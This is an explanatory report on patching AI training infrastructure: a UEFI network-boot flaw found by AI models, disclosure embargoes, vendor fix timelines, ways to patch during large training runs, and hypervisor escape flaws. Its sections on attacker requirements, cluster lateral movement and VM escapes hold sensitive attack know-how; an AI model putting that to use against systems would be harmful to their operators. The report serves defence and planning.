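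A developer that rents its servers usually has no contract with the server maker. It can ask its cloud provider for the same terms and for the date the provider installed each fix.

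## One firmware flaw followed from discovery to servers

CVE-2026-97631 is a flaw in the network-boot code of EDK II, the open-source base of most UEFI firmware. AI models at Google and Anthropic found it independently in 2026, and both companies published accounts in late November. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. A fix has existed since October, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that it could take months to reach deployed machines.

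### A wrong length calculation from 2008

When a server boots over the network, its UEFI firmware obtains a network address, downloads a start-up program from a boot server and runs it. This procedure, called PXE (Preboot Execution Environment), takes place before an operating system is running. During PXE, other devices on the network may send the server error messages in ICMP, the protocol for reporting delivery problems. The PXE driver copies each error into a field that holds 504 bytes.

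When a message is too long, the driver copies a number of bytes equal to the excess over the limit, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026). It should copy only the part that fits. A second mistake in the same loop makes the driver miscalculate where to write next. An oversized message can therefore overwrite the firmware memory beyond the field. This will at least crash the machine and stop it from booting. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten may also be able to run code before the operating system and its security software have loaded.

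Google's engineers tested how far such an attack could go. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), their code repaired the memory it had damaged, so that the machine kept booting, and then altered the firmware's signature checks. The machine booted an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, the UEFI feature that should reject operating systems without a trusted signature, was still switched on. Intel's Boot Guard wouldn't stop this attack either, because it checks the stored firmware when the server starts, and the attack changes only the copy in memory afterwards.

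The first reports called the flaw 16 years old because they dated it to November 2010, when developers carried the code over to IPv6, the newer internet protocol. Google and Anthropic traced the calculation to April 2008. Since then, maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects, which automatically feed programs malformed input, had tested it.

Quarkslab had already disclosed nine other flaws in NetworkPkg, the package that contains the driver, in January 2024. It called them PixieFail and said it had found them in a "cursory inspection". Everyone who builds on EDK II depended on this code, but the package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention.

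### Two discoveries a few months apart

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system based on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code before an engineer sees the result. Anthropic found the flaw in early September with an unreleased research model that worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

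Faisal says the discoveries came within weeks of each other, but The Hacker News gives dates three to four months apart. Anthropic argues that if two companies could find the flaw independently, others with similar tools could have found it too. It expects such double discoveries to become more frequent, according to 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

As a rough estimate, suppose new finders turn up at random, one every four months on average. The chance that somebody else finds a flaw during an embargo of *t* months is then 1 − e^(−t/4), which is about 22% for one month and 71% for five. The four-month figure comes from a single case, which made the news partly because two companies had found the same flaw, so the average flaw may stay hidden for longer. But attackers don't announce the flaws they find, so more than two parties could have found this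 one.

A firmware embargo can realistically last five months. AMI learned of the PixieFail flaws on August 3, 2023, more than five months before they became public, according to Sarvepalli, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosures.

For the 2026 flaw, Google and Anthropic pooled their research and fixes. They coordinated the disclosure through Akrites, a group the Linux Foundation helped set up that year to handle flaws found by AI. The flaw leaked anyway, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Embargoes on open-source code are also hard to end without exposing the fix early. TianoCore merged the fix into its public code on October 15 and published the advisory on October 22. For those seven days, anyone who followed changes to EDK II could study the fix, while operators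 had no advisory to act on.

EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping such flaws secret achieves little when somebody else's AI can easily find them again. Earlier disclosure would have let many operators switch off network boot in May without waiting for a patch. But it would also have given attackers a description of the flaw months before corrected firmware was available from any server maker. Even publishing only the advice to switch off network boot would have revealed which package to search, and Madhavapeddy's agents reportedly needed little more information than that to find a different flaw.

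A shorter embargo seems the better compromise if server makers use the time to build and test fixes. HPE had corrected firmware ready the day the MegaRAC flaw was disclosed, but its corrected builds for the flaw followed here are dated 20 to 22 days after the advisory.

### From the merged fix to server firmware

The table starts from the merge, because from that day any company could copy the fix.

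| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| October 15 | TianoCore merges the fix into EDK II | 0 |
| October 22 | TianoCore publishes its advisory | 7 |
| October 26 | Microsoft fixes Project Mu, its own variant of EDK II | 11 |
| October 30 | Amazon fixes the firmware package in Amazon Linux 2 | 15 |
| November 11–13 | HPE's first corrected server builds | 27–29 |
| Last full week of November | EDK II's next stable release includes the fix | 39–45 |

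HPE's builds cover several server families, including ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy and Apollo. The dates show when HPE made the builds, and customers may have had to wait longer to download them, as they apparently did with ASUS's MegaRAC fix. The builds predate the stable release, so HPE must have taken the fix from the development code or received it privately. A server maker that takes only stable releases could hardly have started work on the fix before December.

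By December 2, Supermicro had corrected firmware available for some models, but owners of many older boards had to request it. AMD was referring customers to their hardware makers. Anthropic says it is also working with AMI, Insyde, Intel and Dell, but Reyes could confirm corrected builds only from HPE (*AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*, 2026). Owners of Dell or Lenovo servers therefore had to check the maker's advisories for each model.

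The public records could mislead anyone doing so. As Reyes points out, TianoCore's advisory still described the flaw as unpatched after the stable release with the fix had come out, and the release notes didn't mention it. Every release since 2008 contained the flaw, and the CVE record lists releases up to August 2026 as affected, but the advisory named only the development code of September 14. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) accordingly described a danger to systems running "a specific development build".

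Linux distributions such as Amazon Linux, Debian and Ubuntu package a version of EDK II, called OVMF, as firmware for virtual machines. Updating that package protects the virtual machines that use it but doesn't change the firmware of the physical server underneath, so a scanner that checks only installed packages could report a server as fixed when it is still vulnerable. In early December, Debian's stable release was still unfixed and Ubuntu hadn't finished assessing the flaw.

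Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take six to twelve months or more to reach deployed hardware. Counting from the merge, this fix would arrive between mid-April and mid-October 2027, or later. HPE took about one month of that time to produce its build. If the estimate holds for HPE's customers, many of their servers will wait at least another five months for installation, and a faster server maker wouldn't shorten that wait. For owners of the older Supermicro boards, the wait for a build may be much longer than HPE's one month.

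### What an attacker needs

The attack works only while a server is booting over the network. According to ThreatRoundup, Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, says the flaw doesn't expose systems that boot from a local disk or are already running. Network boot takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. During that time, the attacker must be able to send messages to the server from the local network, but doesn't need a password.

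An attacker needs nothing more to crash the server, but to run code on it they must also know its exact firmware build, which determines where code and data are in memory. This requirement is an obstacle on an unfamiliar network, but a much weaker one in a cluster of identical servers, where an intruder with administrator rights on one server can look up the build that the others run.

OVMF also makes exploits easier to develop. The vulnerable driver is part of the shared code, so an attacker can practise on a virtual machine instead of a real server. The attacker would then need to adapt the exploit to the server's own build. Neither Google nor Anthropic has given a figure for how long a model would take to do this.

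ThreatRoundup reported on December 2 that three repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub appeared to contain exploit code. It didn't say whether the code worked, and warned that fake exploits that infect the downloader's computer are common. Nobody had reported an attack, and the flaw wasn't in the KEV catalogue. EPSS, a statistical system that predicts which flaws attackers will use, gave it a 1.7% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, which is low but higher than for 78% of CVEs. As with BMCs, defenders could easily miss an attack, because it would run before any security software loads.

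### Clusters that boot over the network

Operators of large clusters usually install, reinstall and recover servers by network boot rather than one at a time from a disk. Some clusters keep no operating system on the servers and load one over the network at every start. Many servers also try the network first whenever they power on, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), so a server with an operating system on its own disk can still be vulnerable at each restart.

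A few minutes per boot add up across a cluster. Suppose an operator has 4,000 servers, each restarts once every 30 days, and each spends two minutes in network boot. Each server is vulnerable for only two minutes a month, but the cluster has about 133 restarts a day, with a combined network boot time of about four and a half hours. An intruder who already controls one server on the boot network can therefore wait for another to restart.

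Such an intruder could use a flaw in a GPU driver or container toolkit to gain control of one host, then wait for neighbouring servers to restart. Code that runs before the operating system can alter the system as it loads and remain in control when the server later receives model weights. After a break-in, operators usually reinstall the affected servers, often over the network. A network reinstall exposes the servers to the firmware flaw if the intruder still controls another machine on that network.

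The simplest compensating control is to switch off network boot on servers that start from their own disks. Operators can usually change this setting remotely through the BMC. The change takes effect at the next restart, which is soon enough because a running server isn't vulnerable. An operator that still needs network boot for reinstallation can enable it only for that purpose. If one restart in ten is a reinstallation, the four and a half hours a day in the example fall to about 27 minutes.

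Clusters that load their operating system over the network at every start can't do this. Their operators should put network boot on a separate network and configure the switches so that each server can reach the boot server but not other servers. An intruder on one server then can't send messages directly to another while it boots. The boot server becomes more important to protect, since it can still reach every server.

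Operators can also filter out oversized ICMP errors. ThreatRoundup advises against blocking ICMP completely, because machines rely on some of its messages to learn the largest packet that a route can carry. Messages between two servers inside the boot network don't pass through a firewall at its edge, so the switches would have to filter them.

After PixieFail, Sarvepalli recommended that firmware vendors consider moving to more secure methods such as HTTPS Boot, in which the server checks the boot server's certificate and downloads its software over an encrypted connection. HTTPS Boot uses a different driver, so it should avoid CVE-2026-97631 if PXE is off. But it still relies on other network code from the same unmaintained package. Operators also have to set up new boot servers and certificates, which for most will take longer than switching off PXE, or isolating it where they can't switch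 it off.

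## Patching a cluster during a training run

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning all the GPUs work on the same step at the same time. In each step, every GPU processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then combine their results, and none can start the next step until this exchange is complete. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds.

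If one server restarts to install a patch, the others soon stall waiting for its results. They usually can't continue without it, because the communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts. The operator has to stop the training program on every server, replace the missing one, rebuild the connections and load the last checkpoint. OpenAI describes such workloads as a "failure amplifier", because a single fault does more damage in a larger job.

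### What each kind of update interrupts

| What the operator has to do | What this can update | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the training program | Training code and the libraries in its container | The server stays up |
| Reload the GPU driver | The driver and the GPU firmware that comes with it | Every program that uses the GPUs has to close |
| Reboot | The Linux kernel and some network card firmware | The server is away for minutes |
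| Cut and restore the power | UEFI, stored GPU firmware, logic chips and some network cards | The server is away for longer, and installing the firmware can take up to two hours |

Most security fixes below the container need at least a driver reload. *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) reports that most maintenance on hypervisor hosts at the cloud company Akamai requires a reboot.

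Recovering from hardware faults involves steps similar to those for patching. In *From Detection to Recovery*, Lablup (2026) analysed a cluster of 63 servers with 504 GPUs that trained a Korean language model. The driver reported ten GPU failures in 55 days. By NVIDIA's classification, two needed only a program restart, six a GPU reset and two a reboot. A run can therefore restart many times without any server loading a new kernel or firmware.

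### How often runs stop anyway

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, either for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for changes to the configuration or data. The paper also reports that firmware and kernel upgrades caused at least one interruption a day, which would be at least 54, more than the 47 planned. The difference may come from unplanned maintenance on single servers, which the paper classifies as unexpected interruptions.

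Newer runs stop about as often but lose less time. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine a day, hardly more than Llama 3 had on half as many GPUs. Host maintenance caused 42 of the 678 interruptions they classify. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time training. If interruptions caused all of the lost time, the average interruption lost five to eight minutes.

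*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One had 175 incidents in three months, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data. The other had 125 incidents in one month, including 31 deliberate restarts. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs, its own AI chips, and its report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), mentions hardware interruptions several times an hour.

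| Run | Chips | Interruptions per day | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 GPUs | 8.6 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | About 2 | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 9,600 GPUs | About 4 | Up to 97% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | Several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, reported in 2026 | About 32,000 GPUs | About 9 | 95–97% |

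The companies define interruptions and training time differently, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a large run stops at least twice a day for reasons unrelated to security.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a 100,000-GPU run to fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. If each restart took the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) would go to training. The run would restart 80 times a day, so one more restart for a patch would make little difference. But nobody would want to operate a cluster this way, and Meta redesigned the training method instead.

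### Stopping the whole run at a checkpoint

The simplest method is to save a checkpoint, stop the run, patch every server at once and resume the run. It can update any layer, including those whose versions have to match across the cluster.

A planned stop also destroys less work than a failure, and usually almost none, because the operator can save a checkpoint immediately beforehand. *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of fault-tolerance methods, points out that the work lost in a failure can't exceed the interval between checkpoints. The standard Young–Daly formula gives the best interval as √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). Wan and colleagues measured 13 seconds for a conventional save on 16,384 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, about one every 10,000 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 13 × 10,000), or about 510 seconds. A failure would then destroy about four minutes of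 work on average.

The main risk is that some servers won't restart after being patched. If 1% of 2,000 servers fail, the operator needs 20 replacements before the run can continue, and a faulty patch could disable all 2,000.

### Rotating servers through a spare pool

Operators of large runs keep spare servers ready to replace broken ones. They can patch these spares first, swap them into the run, then patch the servers they removed and use those for the next swap. After enough swaps, every server in the run has the patch.

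Small clusters keep proportionally larger pools of spare servers. Lablup describes 3 spares for 60 training servers, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an open model, describes 4 for 60. ByteDance uses the daily failure rate of a single server to size its pool to cover 99% of cases, which means 4 spares for a job on 1,024 servers. These spares run self-checks and install their software in advance, then wait in a low-power mode.

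Google has used spare hardware for maintenance since at least its first Gemini models. Its TPUs come in cubes of 64 chips, and optical switches can rearrange the connections between cubes in about 10 seconds. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google kept a few cubes in each group of 4,096 chips free for hot standbys and rolling maintenance. Its newer Ironwood system can run four jobs of 32 cubes each with 16 cubes left over, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

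Rotation can't update a switch that the remaining servers depend on. It also doesn't suit a fix that requires every server to change version at once. In an ordinary synchronous run, each swap still restarts the whole job.

### What a patch costs on 16,000 GPUs

Suppose a run uses 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 servers, and a patch takes one hour per server, including the reboot and a short test. The operator can patch any number of servers in parallel, and all of them return to service. Restarting the job takes 10 minutes however many servers were patched, and the operator saves a checkpoint before every planned stop, so no work is lost.

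Restarting 16,000 GPUs takes 10 minutes, which alone loses 2,667 GPU-hours. A full stop for the patch lasts 70 minutes and loses about 18,700 GPU-hours, or 0.09% of a 54-day run. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the full stop costs about $56,000.

Suppose instead that the operator has 40 patched spares, 2% of the run, and swaps in 40 servers at a time. Replacing all 2,000 takes 50 swaps. If each swap has its own restart, the restarts lose 50 × 2,667 = 133,300 GPU-hours. The 320 GPUs in the pool are also unavailable for training during the 58 hours this takes, which adds 18,700. The total is 152,000 GPU-hours, about eight times the loss from stopping everything once.

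Rotation uses far fewer GPU-hours if the operator makes each swap when a failure has already stopped the run. At Llama 3's rate of one interruption every 2.8 hours, 50 swaps take 5.8 days and add no restarts. The only overhead is the pool, which occupies 320 GPUs for 139 hours, or 44,500 GPU-hours.

| Method | Cost in GPU-hours | Time until the last server has the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One full stop | 18,700 | 70 minutes |
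| Rotating 2% at a time, each with its own restart | 152,000 | 58 hours |
| Rotating 2% at each failure | 44,500 | 5.8 days |

The full stop is both the cheapest and the fastest option as long as the patch takes less than about 2.6 hours per server. Rotation is useful mainly because it is safer, since the operator discovers a faulty patch after installing it on 40 servers instead of 2,000.

If the operator can borrow servers from other jobs, a larger pool speeds up rotation without using more GPU-hours. With 200 spares, the rotation needs only ten failures and takes 28 hours. It still uses 44,500 GPU-hours, because five times as many GPUs sit idle for a fifth of the time. An operator with only eight spares, roughly ByteDance's proportion, would need 250 failures, or 29 days. Even 28 hours is longer than the half day Claude Mythos Preview took for one of its Linux exploits, so the full stop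 is better for an urgent kernel flaw.

### Combining updates with failure recovery

ByteDance already installs some updates to its training software during failure recovery. For urgent changes such as bug fixes, the system stops the run immediately. Less urgent changes, including new software versions, wait for the next failure. If none occurs within a set time, for example 24 hours, the system stops the run to install them.

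ByteDance also updates code inside the existing containers instead of replacing them. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds from the request until the job resumed, compared with 768 seconds for returning all the servers to the scheduler and starting again. But this method can't update the GPU driver, the kernel or any firmware, because these are outside the container. To patch those, the operator has to stop the run for longer or wait until a server has left it.

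A security team could use the same rule with a shorter time limit, based on how soon it expects an exploit. The rule gives researchers some control over when the run stops but prevents them from postponing the patch indefinitely. Tenants may need their provider's cooperation for host updates, although Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events with TPUs in All Capacity mode* describes how customers can start the maintenance themselves.

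### Live patching the kernel

Linux can replace parts of its kernel without rebooting. The operator loads a module with corrected versions of the flawed functions, and the kernel redirects calls from the old functions to the new ones. It switches each running program to the new functions only when that program isn't executing one of the old ones. The training job keeps its memory and connections, so it doesn't need to restart.

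Live patching suits small fixes, such as adding a missing length check. A fix that changes how the kernel arranges its data is much harder to live patch, because data already in memory still has the old layout. Linux distributors therefore provide live patches only for selected serious flaws and certain kernel versions. Operators still have to reboot into a newer kernel eventually. Because a live patch disappears when the server restarts, they must also install the corrected kernel on disk or reapply the patch at startup.

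Distributors' live patches generally don't cover NVIDIA's driver, which NVIDIA releases separately from the kernel. A kernel live patch also can't change the firmware of a GPU, BMC or network card, or fix UEFI. Live patching therefore protects a training cluster well against Linux flaws like those in Anthropic's tests, but not against the 98 driver flaws in NVIDIA's September bulletin.

Even a live patch needs testing, because if it crashes the kernel on one server, the whole run stops. An operator who applies it to every server at once also has no unpatched servers to fall back on.

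### Training that continues with fewer servers

Elastic training lets a run continue while some of its servers are offline. Meta's version divides the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model and thousands of GPUs. When a server fails, only its replica stops. The others continue with less data per step, and the stopped replica copies the current weights from one of them when it returns.

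In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on model quality, but they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated. Google's elastic system loses tens of seconds per interruption and continues at about 97% of normal speed while the failed group of chips recovers. About 3.3% of the time in the Gemini 2.5 run went to rare cases in which the elastic system failed.

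None of these sources describes a security rollout, but an operator could use the same mechanism to take replicas out for patching one at a time. In the example above, ten replicas of 1,600 GPUs would each be away for an hour, losing 16,000 GPU-hours. If removing and returning each replica stalled the whole run for a combined three minutes, the run would lose another 8,000. The total of 24,000 is close to the loss from a full stop, and the rollout would take about ten and a half hours. The operator could also stop after the first replica if something went wrong.

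*LiveR* (2026) describes a system that changes the number of GPUs without ending the training program. It spent 99.5% of a day training despite 47 such changes, compared with 91% and 93% for two systems that stop and restart the program. The test used only 32 GPUs, so it gives little evidence of how long rebuilding connections would take in a large run. At Meta, that step alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

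Elastic training can't help with patching software that must be the same version on every replica, such as the library replicas use to exchange results. It also can't help with patching the switches between replicas, though better networks may allow this during a run. OpenAI developed MRC, a protocol that keeps jobs running through network faults, with Microsoft, NVIDIA and three other companies. MRC spreads traffic over many paths and avoids those that fail, so an operator can restart a switch in the upper layers of the network without stopping the run. A server connected through only one switch would still lose its connection when that switch restarted.

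### When a whole rack is one unit

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks each hold 72 GPUs, with four in each of 18 compute trays. NVLink switches connect the GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one large machine. Patching one tray at a time would interrupt less work, but the versions in a rack often have to match. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* says these systems need a coordinated upgrade of all compute and NVLink shelves. For one GB300 release, NVIDIA warned that updating only part of the rack could cause incompatibilities when the system recovers from NVLink faults.

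A rack update involves many parts. The version list for a single GB200 compute tray in NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* has 27 entries, so a rack's 18 trays have 486, not counting the switches. Operators can update different trays at the same time, but within each tray NVIDIA tells them to install the BMC package before the GPU board package, with a power cycle after each. According to Lenovo, the operator also has to update the network card firmware on a GB300 tray separately for each of four ports. NVIDIA's automated process allows up to 120 minutes for the switch firmware, though a normal update may be much quicker.

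A coordinated update on these racks takes 72 GPUs out of the run, while the smallest swap with eight-GPU servers takes out 8. A spare pool of 2% of 16,000 GPUs is 320 GPUs, or four racks with 32 GPUs left over, so the operator has to choose between four and five racks. A developer that trains on such racks should therefore plan for whole spare racks, which cost more than spare servers but also protect the run when a switch tray fails.

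### Testing a patch before the whole run depends on it

In a staged rollout, the operator installs a patch on a few machines, checks them, and then moves on to larger groups. Meta (2024) does this with what it calls maintenance trains. A train takes a small group of servers out of service, installs all pending upgrades, returns the servers, and moves on to the next group until it has covered the entire fleet. In choosing the group size, the company weighs how often training jobs are interrupted against how many servers must stand in reserve, since larger groups mean fewer interruptions but require more reserve servers.

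Meta's trains stop automatically when the reserve runs out, and the system removes upgrades that keep failing. Meta can run emergency trains for urgent fixes. The central coordinating program also ensures that a server has the required upgrades before it returns to production. In 2024, Meta was updating more than 50 components, so several rollouts were usually under way at once.

During a rollout, servers in the same training run have different versions of the lower layers. Meta accepts this but keeps everything inside the job's container identical across servers. It reports that hard incompatibilities are rare, except between CUDA versions. NVIDIA has stricter rules for its racks, so Meta's experience with separate servers may not apply to those racks.

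Small tests can miss problems that appear only at full size. In the Korean cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Slow servers are also easy to overlook because they often produce no error message. Lablup's operators recognized some only by comparing the speed of different sessions. Since every GPU waits for the slowest one, a patch that slows 40 servers by 3% can slow the entire run by 3%. Over 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, that slowdown would waste 622,000 GPU-hours, more than 30 times as many as the full stop in the example.

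They can detect such a slowdown by swapping in a few patched servers and checking whether those servers are regularly the last to finish a step. They can also check the calculations' results. After some code changes, ByteDance goes back several steps and repeats them to confirm that the training curve is identical down to the last bit. Repeating ten 20-second steps takes a little over three minutes.

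Vendors' releases also contain regressions. The GB300 release mentioned above went back to an earlier version of the UEFI firmware, which didn't natively support memory from Micron and Hynix, so NVIDIA told operators with those modules to install an additional patch. Maintenance tools can also slow training, as happened at ByteDance when an NVIDIA diagnostic tool removed a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed constant.

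But old firmware has faults too. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug contributed to the 30 interruptions from drive failures by making some drives read-only. An operator that refuses all firmware updates for the sake of stability would keep bugs like this one.

### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of patching quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that organizations are racing to fix flaws found with AI, and that this rush can itself cause failures. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes experts who consider emergency patches a major cause of some outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many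 as a year earlier.

The evidence for individual outages is weaker. The outage most clearly linked to patching is the failure of an internal network at the US National Security Agency on November 17. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after patching for the PHP flaws, some systems did "not come back up" as expected, but the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Apple blamed an internal update for its outage, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, but neither said a rushed security patch was responsible.

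Slowing down a rollout helps only if the operator is running tests that could detect the fault. Microsoft traced its November 11 outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, so a rollout lasting months hadn't revealed the problem.

As Clayton described, the practical danger for a training cluster is that servers don't restart. An operator can reduce this risk by rebooting a sample of servers of every model and firmware version before stopping the whole cluster, and by keeping the previous driver and kernel ready to reinstall. Firmware is harder to reverse because some devices don't allow older versions to be installed. A hurried firmware update therefore needs more testing than a hurried driver update, even if both fix equally serious flaws.

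### Whether a long run can be patched

Meta upgraded firmware and kernels while it trained Llama 3 and still spent over 90% of the time training, which suggests that operators can patch during a run that lasts for weeks. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for replacing servers during training, lists urgent security patches and driver updates among the interruptions that operators should expect.

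The argument for postponing a patch is more convincing for some updates. A new driver may slightly change the results of calculations, and researchers investigating an instability have good reason to keep everything else constant for a few days. A rack update may take longer than the operator can pause the run at that moment. In these cases the operator can postpone the patch until a set date and use a compensating control in the meantime, such as keeping untrusted code off the affected servers.

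Routine maintenance takes much longer than the training run requires. Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues (2026), in *PIMS*, report that Meta aims to roll out a new operating system to its whole fleet in 45 days and new firmware in 90 days. These targets are for ordinary upgrades across millions of servers, so they don't show how fast Meta could patch one cluster in an emergency. But in the example, a rotation that relied only on failures that would have happened anyway reached every server in 5.8 days. Most of a 45-day schedule is therefore due to caution and the limited number of spare servers.

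An operator that patched only between runs would take longer to apply fixes than one using the rotation. If a fix were equally likely to arrive on any day of a 54-day run, the operator would delay it by 27 days on average to avoid a 70-minute stop.

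## Hypervisors and the cloud provider's patch schedule

A developer that rents virtual machines depends on its provider to patch the hypervisor, which keeps customers on the same server from reading each other's data. On Linux, the hypervisor has two main parts. KVM is part of the host's kernel and runs the virtual machines, called guests, using the processor's virtualization features. A virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, is an ordinary program that creates the virtual machine and supplies its devices, so each virtual machine corresponds to one Linux process on the host (Wilhelm, 2021).

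In a virtual-machine escape, code inside a guest reads the host's memory or takes control of the host. An attacker who exploits the monitor has only that process's privileges at first, but exploiting a flaw in the host's kernel gives far more. For example, *ITScape* describes a flaw in KVM on Arm processors that lets a guest run commands with the host kernel's privileges, which are enough to control every other guest on the machine.

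### Who patches what

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* show how the provider and its customers divide patching. When a flaw is in Google's hypervisor, Google patches the hosts and customers don't have to do anything. For Copy Fail, a 2026 Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user become administrator, Google told customers to update the kernels in their virtual machines. Customers may also have to act on processor flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three that could leak data between programs. Google's customers had to patch their operating systems, then stop and restart their virtual machines.

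According to the cloud company Vercel, small virtual machines have become the standard way to isolate code that AI agents run. This gives AI developers that rent bare-metal servers a reason to run their own hypervisor, which they then have to patch.

Even a cluster without virtual machines can be vulnerable. TuxCare, which sells live patches for Linux, warns that any ordinary user who can open KVM's device file on a server can start a virtual machine, become its administrator and attack the host from inside it. Operators should disable KVM on training servers that don't need it.

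### Six escapes in six months

Between June and November 2026, researchers published at least six flaws that let a guest reach a Linux host.

| Flaw | Month | Vulnerable hosts | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June | Arm | Control of the host |
| Januscape | July | Intel and AMD, with nested virtualization | Control of the host, or a crash |
| Zapscape | August | Intel and AMD | Control of the host |
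| Unnamed KVM flaw | September | Arm, with nested virtualization | Read and write access to the host kernel's memory |
| PwnEscape | October | Hosts that process guests' network traffic in the Linux kernel | Host memory; in lab tests, control of the host |
| CVE-2026-99312 | November | AMD, with nested virtualization | Read and write access to the host's memory |

Nested virtualization lets a guest virtual machine run guests of its own. Switching it off is a compensating control for at least three of the six flaws, including the September flaw reported in The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026). Most of these attacks require administrator rights inside the guest, but the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* notes that cloud customers commonly have them.

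The November flaw let Oren Yomtov of the security company Terra Security read about 127 GB of a host's memory from a virtual machine rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On the researchers' own server, a guest also changed the host kernel's memory. KVM had kept using a table of memory addresses after releasing the memory that held it, a mistake developers introduced in 2022 while fixing another flaw. The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 8.8, but Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 because it considered only the risk of a crash. An operator who sorted patches by Red Hat's score could have delayed this one.

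Large training jobs are less exposed to other customers than these cases suggest. Providers usually rent out an eight-GPU server as a single virtual machine, so no other customer's virtual machine runs on that host. But the developer's scheduler or storage controller may run in a small virtual machine on a shared host, and that machine's memory can contain the credentials for the whole cluster. Smaller models may also share a server, or even a GPU, with other customers, which exposes them to flaws in virtual-GPU software such as CVE-2026-47574.

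Attackers have used escapes before a patch existed. On March 4, 2025, Broadcom, which owns the virtualization company VMware, released fixes for three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. *The MAESTRO Breakout*, by tralsesec, analyses a toolkit that uses one flaw to find where the host process keeps its data and others to corrupt that data. On March 6, Google Cloud said its customers' VMware systems were either patched or being updated. Each customer had its own physical hosts, so an escape could reach only that customer's virtual machines.

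### Slower leaks through the processor

Some attacks read memory without taking control of the host. Processors predict which instructions come next and run them early, and a wrong prediction can leave measurable traces of secret data. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich exploited this behavior in an attack called VMScape, which read the memory of the QEMU process from inside a guest at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. At that rate, a 32-byte encryption key takes one second to read once the attacker has found it, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 1,000 years. The danger for an AI developer is therefore that an attacker steals a key that unlocks stored weights.

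Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed the same year that providers' defences against older processor flaws were incomplete. They combined a flaw known since 2018 with a newer technique to read a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. On AWS they could read some of the host's data but not other guests' data, because AWS had additional protections, a difference no tenant could have seen beforehand.

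### What AI models have found

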